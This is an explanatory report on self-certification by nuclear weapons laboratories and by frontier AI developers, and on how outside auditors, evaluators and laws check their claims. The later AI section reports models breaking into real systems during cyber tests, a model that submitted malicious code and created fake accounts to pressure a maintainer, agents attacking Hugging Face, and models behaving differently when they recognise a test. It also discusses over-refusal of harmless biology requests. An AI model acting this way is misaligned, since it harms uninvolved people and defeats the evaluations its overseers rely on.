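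In 1997 Congress passed a provision protecting the directors' candour. It became law on 18 November, three weeks after Schlesinger told a Senate hearing that the directors' testimony on nuclear testing had suddenly changed. The provision was formerly section 2538 of title 50 of the U.S. Code and is now section 6126 of title 10.

Under the U.S. Code, nobody may "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" a laboratory director who presents professional views on the stockpile to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. The same protection covers the heads of the production plants and the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council. Until Congress amended the provision in 2013, the ban applied only to representatives of the President. It now applies to any individual, which seems to include executives of the companies that employ the directors.

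The section doesn't mention anyone lower down, so it doesn't protect a staff physicist, a red team member or a reviewer from the rival laboratory. Nor would it protect Richard Morse, who said that colleagues had excluded him from the review of the W76. General whistleblower laws protect contractors' employees who report lawbreaking or danger, but may not protect those who disagree about the size of an uncertainty.

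The section also sets no penalty for violating it. It protects a director's views on facilities as well as warheads, so a director may argue for a new factory as freely as report a fault in a warhead. It adds only that this freedom does not affect the government's internal budget process.

### Faults that the weapons establishment reported

The best argument for trusting the laboratories would be a record of reporting faults that would have been easier to hide. Robert Barker, the Pentagon's senior adviser on nuclear weapons from 1986 to 1992, described something like this to the Senate in 1999. He said the Energy Department had repeatedly informed him of "catastrophic failures" in weapon types that had seemed sound the day before. Using a comparison from John Nuckolls, a former director of Livermore, he likened these failures to the recall of an entire car model rather than a defect in a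 single car.

He did not name the weapons or say how many there were. He was also arguing for nuclear tests, which he said had been critical to finding some of the faults. The laboratories wanted to keep testing then, so reports of unexpected failures helped their case. A similar report today would be more awkward for them, because it would cast doubt on stewardship.

The faulty capacitors of 2019 are a more recent case, with a public timeline. Capacitors store electric charge. NNSA had chosen one commercial type for both the B61-12, a refurbished bomb, and Alteration 370, an update to the Navy's W88 warhead. The House Armed Services Committee's *Status of the B61-12 Life Extension and W88 Alteration 370 Programs* (2020) contains testimony and written answers from Charles Verdon, who ran NNSA's weapons programmes.

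NNSA selected the capacitor in 2014, and tests over the next four years showed no failures. In December 2018 one failed in an extended life test at a company working for NNSA's Kansas City plant. Sandia repeated the test early in 2019 and confirmed the failure by April. NNSA told Congress in May that both programmes might be late.

The capacitors still met their requirements at that point. The tests had stressed them beyond their planned use to find out whether they would last 20 to 30 years, and only a few had failed. In June a panel advised NNSA to replace them and accept the delay, and NNSA took the advice. The panel's members came from the Air Force, the Navy, a Pentagon electronics agency, Pennsylvania State University, Northrop Grumman and Honeywell, which runs the Kansas City plant.

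The original capacitors cost about $5 each and the replacements about $75. Verdon expected a delay of 18 to 20 months that would cost $600 million to $700 million for the B61-12 and $120 million to $150 million for the W88. Reif (2019), in *U.S. Bomb Programs Face Delays, Cost Hikes*, reported a total of up to $850 million.

NNSA therefore gave up its schedule because of a failure that might not have appeared for decades, which is good evidence that the system can act on bad news. But this was an easy case. An outside company had found the first failure, so Sandia and NNSA could not easily have kept it quiet, and engineers could settle the matter on a test bench, which they can't do for an explosive package.

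The timing was less creditable, because the first failure came only a year before NNSA was due to produce the first updated W88, in December 2019. The laboratory that designs a component decides, with the production plant, which tests to run and when. Verdon said that NNSA had underestimated how much commercial parts could vary between batches and would test them earlier in future.

Reported faults also can't show how many others a laboratory noticed and explained away. Barker's recalls and the capacitors show that the weapons establishment sometimes reports bad news, but not how often.

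### A permanent outside panel

In 2006 Civiak asked Congress to appoint an independent commission to examine cheaper ways of maintaining the stockpile. The commission would have dealt mainly with policy. A permanent panel with its own budget, staff and access to the secret evidence could do more by choosing its own questions, paying for its own calculations and following a doubtful margin from year to year.

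Congress has already ordered regular second opinions on some subjects. The law requires NNSA to seek an assessment of pit ageing from JASON by 2030, and an NNSA advisory committee must review progress on that research every two years. NNSA must also give Congress independent cost estimates at set stages of a warhead programme. Congress permits independent calculations of whether an existing warhead will work, but does not require them.

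The panel would be harder to staff than to fund. One per cent of the 2026 budget for stewardship research is $33 million, about 80 times what Strategic Command's advisory group spends in a year. But the panel would have to recruit designers from Los Alamos and Livermore, which would weaken both laboratories, or spend years training newcomers. Each new member would also have to see secret designs that the government has good reason to show to as few people as possible.

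A permanent panel would develop its own interests too. It might feel pressure to find problems so that Congress would keep funding it, and members who had worked at the laboratories might still be loyal to them. These interests would at least differ from a director's, so agreement between the panel and the director would be stronger evidence than agreement between the director and a red team.

### Assessment by the Defense Department

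The military has a strong reason to want an honest judgement of the warheads, because it depends on them working. It also has some of the necessary expertise. Hruby noted that the Defense Department already assesses the security of the weapons separately, and the panel on the capacitors included electronics specialists from the armed services. The department could probably take over much of the work of judging fuzes, batteries and other parts that engineers can test.

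The Defense Department could not easily take over judging the explosive package. It would have to create a third group of warhead designers, or borrow people from the laboratories and depend on them again. Even Barker, the Pentagon's senior specialist, learned of failures from the Energy Department. At the 2019 hearing, Lieutenant General Richard Clark of the Air Force told Congress that he could not stress enough how much his service relied on NNSA.

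The department also has its own interests. It sets the military requirements, wants new weapons on time and may prefer a replacement to a repair. If it became the sole judge, it could also accept a warhead that missed a requirement, since it wrote the requirement.

### Stronger rights for dissenters

Extending section 6126 to staff scientists and reviewers would take only a few words. A fuller reform would let any of them send a classified technical objection to the Nuclear Weapons Council or the defence committees, with the director's reply attached. This would pose little risk to secrecy, because the committees already receive the directors' letters, and no expertise would be lost, because the dissenters are already experts.

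A congressional committee that received Morse's calculations and a rebuttal from Los Alamos could not tell which was right. It would need a group like JASON to compare them, so rights for dissenters would work best together with an outside panel. Some scientists would also use those rights to continue arguments they had already lost on the merits. Requiring each objection to identify the disputed calculation or test would discourage this and give reviewers something to check.

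### Changing the warheads less

Another approach is to make the warheads easier to judge. Civiak proposed a plan he called "Curatorship", which centred on replacing worn parts with near-identical copies. NNSA would inspect the weapons more thoroughly and replace a part only when it had evidence of a problem. It would change a part's design only if it could no longer obtain or make the original, or if inspection had revealed a serious design flaw. It would not change the design of parts that affect the nuclear explosion, because nobody can test them fully. The old nuclear tests would then remain good evidence, and the laboratories would have fewer reasons to rely on new calculations.

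He estimated that this would cut NNSA's weapons spending by $2 billion in the first year, from $6.4 billion, and that $1.2 billion of the saving would come from research. He also wanted Congress to restrict NNSA's power to change a warhead without congressional approval.

In 1999, Barker rejected the idea of simply rebuilding old designs. He said that after an interruption in production, the makers of the Navy's Polaris missile could not reproduce its rocket motor from the same specifications. They had to redesign it and bring back retired workers to explain how they had made the original. The Navy could test-fire the new motors, but the laboratories cannot test a rebuilt warhead by exploding it. NNSA later had the same trouble reproducing Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead.

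The capacitors are another reason for caution. Verdon said that outside suppliers had provided about 30% of warhead components during the Cold War and now provided about 70%. If batches of the same commercial part differ, NNSA can order an identical replacement and receive a part that differs from the original. Civiak's plan partly addresses this problem, because engineers can test most such parts before installing them.

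Limiting changes would also limit improvements in safety. According to Barker, only three of the nine weapon types the country planned to keep in 1999 had all three of the most modern safety features, and three had only one. Civiak replied in 2006 that the weapons were already extremely safe. He thought the Navy would gain little from a less sensitive explosive in its warheads, because the fuel in its missiles could detonate anyway.

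Curatorship would not give new people access to secrets, but it would shrink the research programme, which could drive away the scientists Hecker thought the country needed for unexpected problems. The laboratories would still have to judge whether a copy was close enough to the original. That is a narrower question than whether a new design will work, so an outside reviewer could answer it more easily.

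### Does it matter who pays and chooses the checker?

A field experiment in Gujarat, India, gives unusually direct evidence on this question. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. For *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied 473 of these factories over two years.

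Under the existing system, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Some factories could buy a report for about $200 to $300, often less than it would cost to take the measurements. This was possible despite rules that looked strict: auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

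The researchers left about half of the factories in this system. For the others they changed four things:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work with a small profit.
- They sent independent technical teams, unannounced, to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, they paid more to the auditors whose reports had been more accurate.

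Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit. The reform reduced such reports by 80%, to roughly 6%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform changed auditors' behavior and did not simply select more honest auditors. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, responded by polluting less.

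The false readings clustered just below the limit. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the researchers' report to their funder, shows that under the old system 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the independent readings. An auditor who wanted to please a factory apparently chose a figure that passed without looking too good. If many of a laboratory's ratios of margin to uncertainty fell just above an acceptable value, a reviewer with access to them would have reason to look more closely.

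A modest number of repeat checks can deter a lot of cheating. If an auditor falsified readings on ten separate visits, and each visit had an independent 20% chance of a check, the chance of at least one check would be:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89, or 89%

Duflo and colleagues could not separate the effects of their four changes because they introduced them all together. They found some evidence, though not from the experiment, that paying for accuracy added to the improvement. In a separate part of the study, they raised the number of government inspections from about two a year to about four. Inspectors reported more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers suggested that the threat of punishment was still too remote. More inspection of warheads could have a similarly weak effect if nobody had to act on the findings.

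Duflo and colleagues also cite Strobl and Xia (2011), who compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. One agency charged the companies and the other charged investors. The gap between their ratings was wider when the agency that charged the companies seemed to have more business at stake.

The experiment shows that professional standards and formal penalties can fail to stop bias when the party under examination chooses and pays the examiner, and that the same examiners can become more honest when someone else chooses and pays them. It does not show that the weapons laboratories misreport. The results concern private firms that could lose a client, and a laboratory director has no such client. Gujarat's regulator could also check the firms' readings by sampling the same chimney again, whereas nobody can take a second reading of a nuclear explosion.

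### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

A separate regulator does not necessarily solve the problem, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners, but it has long let Boeing's employees do part of that work. The MAX entered service in 2017 with new software that could push the plane's nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*.

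After an 18-month investigation, the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff blamed the 737 MAX accidents on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that they also found Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan.

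The FAA had legal authority, its own experts and no aircraft to sell, but it still depended on the manufacturer for information. A Defense Department office or an outside panel that judged warheads from the laboratories' briefings would be in the same position. To avoid this, it would need the right to see raw data and computer models, and people who knew what to ask for.

Aviation also has feedback that warheads lack, since the crashes revealed the error within two years. The FAA could then take work back from Boeing because it had inspectors able to do it. In 2019 it took over the final check on every new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of quality problems. If the government lost confidence in Los Alamos, only Livermore could take over its warheads at all quickly, which is another argument for keeping two design laboratories.

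The FAA has since returned these checks to Boeing. From September 2025 the company and the agency inspected new aircraft in alternate weeks and reached similar findings. On 17 July 2026 the FAA announced that Boeing could again certify all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft as airworthy (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The FAA's administrator said that government inspectors could now concentrate on finding defects earlier in production.

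Alternating inspections are a sensible way to decide how far to trust a manufacturer, but they have limits. Boeing knew that the FAA would compare the findings, so the results do not show how it will inspect alone. The inspections also checked whether each finished aircraft was fit to fly, whereas the crashes had involved a design fault. A laboratory could likewise inspect individual warheads scrupulously and still be too confident in the design they share.

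### What could a secret programme copy?

The Gujarat reforms would suit the people who review the laboratories better than the directors. The director under review currently chooses the questions for the rival laboratory's team and receives its report, much as factories in Gujarat used to choose their own auditors. The government could change this without giving anyone outside the weapons programme access to a warhead design.

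| Feature | A version for warheads | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The Nuclear Weapons Council draws some of the issues for review by lot | With only two design laboratories, chance can choose the issue but not the reviewer |
| Pay from a central pool | Congress funds red teams and rival teams separately from the laboratory under review | Both laboratories still depend on the weapons budget |
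| Unannounced repeat checks | A second team repeats a random fifth of the inspections and calculations | Nobody can repeat a measurement of the complete explosion |
| Rewards for accuracy | Each laboratory records a prediction before an experiment, and NNSA scores the result | The experiments stop short of a nuclear explosion |
| Alternating inspectors | Livermore occasionally writes the full assessment of a Los Alamos warhead, and the reverse | The work would occupy scarce designers for a long time |

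The government could start with the repeat inspections, because they need only ordinary engineering skills and weapons that Sandia already takes apart. Scored predictions would be more valuable for the explosive package. A laboratory whose experimental results often fell outside its predicted range would have to admit that it had understated its uncertainties, and one whose results always fell well inside the range might be exaggerating them.

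Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme by Rahman (2012) in which a supervisor secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. NNSA could plant an error in a copy of a computer model, or a faulty part in a weapon without its explosive package. If a review team found eight of ten planted faults, NNSA could estimate that the team misses about 20% of faults of that kind. Ten faults would give only a rough estimate, and it would not cover the kinds of problems that nobody had thought to plant.

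## How do frontier AI developers vouch for their own models, and who checks them?

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Like nuclear weapons laboratories, these companies vouch for the dangerous things they make, and each decides whether its own new model is safe enough to release. They test for dangers such as help with biological weapons, automated hacking, and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

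### From finished model to system card

Anthropic publishes a good deal about its procedure. Its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, lists the catastrophes that worry the company most and sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Before releasing a model, staff test several versions of it against these thresholds. One version has no safeguards, because training a model to refuse dangerous requests could hide how much it knows. Staff then judge whether the model has crossed a threshold, choose its safeguards and publish a system card, a report of the test results and the company's conclusions.

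The same company therefore writes the standard, applies it and announces the result. Anthropic acknowledged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 that it had run most of the evaluations in-house. Outside testers also examined the model, and Anthropic wrote that input from such testers contributes to its launch decisions.

Anthropic can also revise the framework. The version it adopted in February 2026 put less weight on whether a model had crossed a fixed threshold and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of an earlier card. The change is defensible because a fixed threshold can be arbitrary, but outsiders can more easily show that a model crossed a threshold than that a company's overall judgement was poor.

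The wording of these judgements is not tied to any published number. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for Claude Mythos 5 because the summary had called the risk from misalignment "low", while the body had called it "very low". In September the company raised the assessment itself to "low", citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its summary gave no probability for either term.

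### The biology decision on Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released a new model in two forms on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same model with fewer safeguards, for organisations that apply to use it.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. To reach CB-2, it would have to do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". It later decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

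The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards at length, quoted the main evidence. In one exercise, participants used the model to work on two problems, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, and graders scored their reports.

Some of the results were worrying. Of the 16 participants who worked on bacteriophages, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth group. The graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. Their estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model released seven weeks earlier, had been 8.4 days.

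No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model cited research that was only superficially relevant and presented small variations on existing work as new ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging novelty and which technical details mattered.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but he objected to the method. Anthropic had not explained what higher number would have changed its answer, and he doubted that judging a series of modest increases this way would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

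That criticism is sound, because participants can only guess what they would have achieved without the model. The low feasibility scores are more reassuring, but the teams had serious operational trouble, which Anthropic thought might come from its products and tools rather than the model's limits. A team with software that worked better might have scored higher.

The threshold has also changed. In April 2026, according to *CB Threat Models*, another online summary, a model would have crossed CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources, to create and use weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on its updated threshold for novel weapons. By September the company described the threshold as functionally replacing rare talent. Replacing an expert sounds harder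 than significantly helping an expert-backed team, so the new wording may be easier for a developer to stay under. It may also better describe what prevents attacks. Either way, Anthropic was free to make the change between one model and the next.

### What a release is worth

Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that customers send to the new model and $40 per million that the model returns. It can earn nothing from the public for a model it doesn't release. In September, WDBO, an American broadcaster, reported that the company planned to go public that autumn, which gave it another reason to want a reassuring safety record and a strong new product.

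The pace of releases leaves little time for testing. Anthropic released three frontier models within ten weeks: Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. A developer that took an extra month over each assessment would spend much of the year selling an older model than its rivals.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, because it had been stopping too many harmless ones. It continued to block virology, toxicology and other work that could serve both medicine and weapons. The change probably helped many honest biologists. It also shows that a company can lose customers by overrating a danger, which gives it a commercial reason to conclude that a safeguard is too strict.

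These motives do not show that anyone reached a false conclusion, and OpenAI recently acted against its own. In the weeks before October 2026, it cancelled its latest model over safety problems found in testing and stopped training its most advanced models, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

### Charges from inside and outside the companies

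David Robinson, the safety leader in that headline, had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. On 3 October he wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", and that OpenAI hurried from one launch to the next. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the company's "culture is broken".

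Robinson mainly objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing a model, watching for trouble and then improving the safeguards. He argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026) and that the failures grow with the models. As an example, he cited a group of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own, which attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted developers to work more like nuclear power stations and busy airports, with several layers of protection against any one person's mistake.

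OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The model's cancellation supports that answer, but it also partly supports Robinson's criticism, because the company became more cautious after its agents had already broken into someone else's systems. Robinson knew the reports better than almost anyone, and his resignation makes the charge more credible, but he criticised haste and did not accuse OpenAI of falsifying a test.

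Anthropic faced a harsher public attack on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The signatories accused Anthropic of warning the world about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop promises to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind. The centre's newsletter, *AISN #86*, reported that the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. The Next Web (2026) reported that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, safety researchers, and people who wanted AI to advance faster.

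The retreat from a unilateral pause is documented, and it is relevant here because a promise to stop makes a threshold binding. But most signatories had not seen Anthropic's internal evidence. Their statement is about the company's conduct and strategy, so it can't establish whether a particular finding, such as the one on biology, was wrong.

Employees do see that evidence. Axios (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many people at the two companies doubted whether their most powerful unreleased models could ever be released safely. Both companies had struggled to contain or control such models in internal tests. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not by itself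 make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back.

Neither company denied the doubts in its answer. The report shows that a system card, which normally appears with a release, can come too late to inform the public about a developer's most dangerous model. It does not show that a published card was misleading, because it concerned models the companies had not released.

### Have developers presented their results selectively?

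The clearest evidence of distortion comes from tests of popularity, not safety. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, visitors compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

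Choosing the highest of several scores raises the published figure even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that random error typically moves a score by 10 points in either direction, and that the errors follow the usual bell curve. The average benefit from luck alone would be:

| Versions tested | Average gain in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
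| 27 | 20 points |

A company can remove the advantage of picking the best of several versions by testing the chosen one again with new voters. Picking the best version is also ordinary product development, and the leaderboard's operators denied that it was unfair for one company to submit more versions than another. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard. But Meta had also entered a version tuned for conversation that differed from the one it released. The tuned version ranked second, and the released one later ranked far lower.

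Some developers chose which leaderboard results to report when the rules let them. Developers also choose most of what goes into a system card, though no comparable study has shown that a developer ran a weapons-risk test 27 times and reported the safest result.

Critics of AI companies' safety evaluations have mostly faulted their reasoning. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety practices, reviewed their reports in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that models often scored well on tests of dangerous knowledge, but the companies usually did not explain why the scores still indicated safety. He also thought the companies made too little effort to draw out the models' full abilities. The reports have since grown much longer, but Mowshowitz made a similar complaint about missing reasons in November 2026.

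A newer difficulty is that models can recognise tests. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits of its behaviour. In 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, it found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) credits the company with measuring this but objects that Anthropic's card for the model hardly estimated how awareness changed its behaviour.

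The effect could be large enough to matter. Suppose, with invented figures for the behaviour, that auditors saw something harmful in 4% of transcripts, and that awareness had completely suppressed it in the 43%. All the harmful cases would then come from the other 57%, and the rate there would be:

0.04 / 0.57 = 0.07, or 7%

On those assumptions, the measured rate would understate the danger by almost half. Awareness could also make the rate overstate the danger, because a model that thinks nothing around it is real may behave more recklessly than it would with real people. Without a measurement, readers do not know whether to adjust the result up or down.

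Anthropic's August risk report disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 11 months on traffic from its contractors. An outsider could not have found this by testing the public model. In *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Constantin (2026) counted the exchanges and noted that the company had downgraded its February verdict. The disclosure suggests that Anthropic is honest, but it also gives reason to doubt the company's earlier assurance.

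### Who grants the evaluators access?

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test a model or review the developer's claims about it. METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own, has reviewed Anthropic's claims several times. Anthropic supplied unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on the February 2026 risk report, drew on five passages withheld from the public, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

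METR's pre-release checks have been shallower. METR (2026) had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An evaluator in this position can notice inconsistencies in the company's figures but can't repeat many of the 212 tests.

METR's reviews also had a narrower scope than a casual reader of a system card might assume. METR (2026) wrote that its work on Opus 5.5 was "not meant to verify claims about compliance" with any of Anthropic's thresholds. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) assessed how much the model could speed up AI research but did not check the biology finding, which would need specialists such as SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

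Anthropic does not pay METR for evaluating its models before release. METR has other funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, which is much of what makes its opinion valuable, and a harsh evaluator might not be invited back.

Anthropic has also had power over the text. METR drafted its summaries for the system cards, and Anthropic could review and edit them before METR approved the final version. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed in October that the company had the right to veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

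METR (2026) found a good way to limit this influence when it reviewed the February report. It published its original review alongside an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, and listed the differences so that readers could see what had changed after the company responded.

Deeper access lets assessors use evidence that the public may not be allowed to see. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more internal information. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that AI was making the company's research about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic should have concluded that it had crossed its threshold for automated research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that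 the evidence could help other developers. METR openly acknowledged this. Outsiders still have to trust METR's conclusion, although METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer than Anthropic does.

An outside evaluator can be useful before it reaches any conclusion, because preparing material for it can lead a company to re-examine its own records. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but an error had connected them to the internet. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, an outside evaluator, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company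 then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's and publish its findings. It also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture fits the spirit of this rule less well than METR does. It is too large to depend on one partner, but its partnership with Anthropic to help businesses adopt Claude gives it a commercial interest in Claude's reputation.

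### Tests by a rival and by a government

Developers can also test each other's models. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning an attack, but judged OpenAI's o3 to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's own models answered more questions and made more mistakes.

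Each company had the expertise to test the other's models and a commercial reason to find faults, yet each published some results favorable to its rival. However, all the models were already on sale, so the exchange could not prevent a bad release. It was also voluntary, so a company that expected to do badly could have stayed out.

Governments have their own testers, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which examines models before and after release with the developers' cooperation. In 2026 it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was then its normal practice, and Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI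 cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

AISI and Anthropic each had a reason to play down their own part in the incident, since AISI had run an unsafe test and Anthropic had made the model that misbehaved. AISI could have emphasised the model's character, and Anthropic the open internet connection and missing safeguards. But AISI published an incident report on its own test on 4 August and later stopped leaving internet access on by default. Anthropic described the set-up but also called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

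The institute later went beyond an exchange of explanations by replaying the scenario with changes, as it described in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Telling the model that its target was a real, unconnected person did not make it attack less often, even though the model often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. This counts against the innocent explanation that the model mistook a real person for part of the exercise. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

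The incident also shows why testers have to repeat an exercise. If the model misbehaves in nine of every 43 runs, a tester would miss the behaviour 31% of the time with five runs, but only about 1% of the time with 20.

### What the law requires

Three American laws and a European code of practice now cover the largest developers. The American laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

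| Rules | Starting date | Main duties | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | None required, but the developer must disclose how far outside evaluators took part |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | No annual audit |
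| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU code of practice | Published July 2025 | Give the EU's AI Office a framework and a risk report on each model; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) sets out New York's rules and compares them with those of the other two states. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers. No American state will therefore compel a large developer to admit an independent auditor until 2028.

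The European code allows wide exceptions to outside evaluation. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The developer is the first to judge whether it meets either condition. Meta declined to sign the code when it appeared.

None of the four requires an official to approve a model before release, and none sets a threshold like CB-2. In California, a large developer instead breaks the law if it ignores its own published framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The ban on such statements exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it can apply to a company that lies about a test result, but probably not to one whose staff honestly interpret an ambiguous result in the most convenient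 way.

The American fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can demand the same for a first offence. The smallest company that meets the revenue test takes in:

$500 million / 365 = about $1.4 million a day

The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue, so it would rarely deter a company from releasing a model a month early, though bad publicity and lawsuits might. The AI Act allows much larger fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

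California also protects employees who report serious dangers. That protection may matter more than the fines, because Robinson and his former colleagues can see things no regulator would know to ask for.

### Proposals for real audits

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants outside examination to resemble a financial audit. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues proposed that auditors with secure access to private information verify developers' claims and judge their practices against common standards. Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its models, so they could catch a fault like the missing biology filters, which no test of a finished model would reveal.

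Brundage and colleagues described four levels of assurance, and wanted all frontier developers to meet the lowest and the most advanced developers to reach the second soon. The lowest level is an audit of limited length. At the highest, auditors would check continuously, using methods designed to work even if the developer tried to deceive them. Labelling each audit with its level would help readers, because "independent" can currently describe either ten days with a model or months inside the company.

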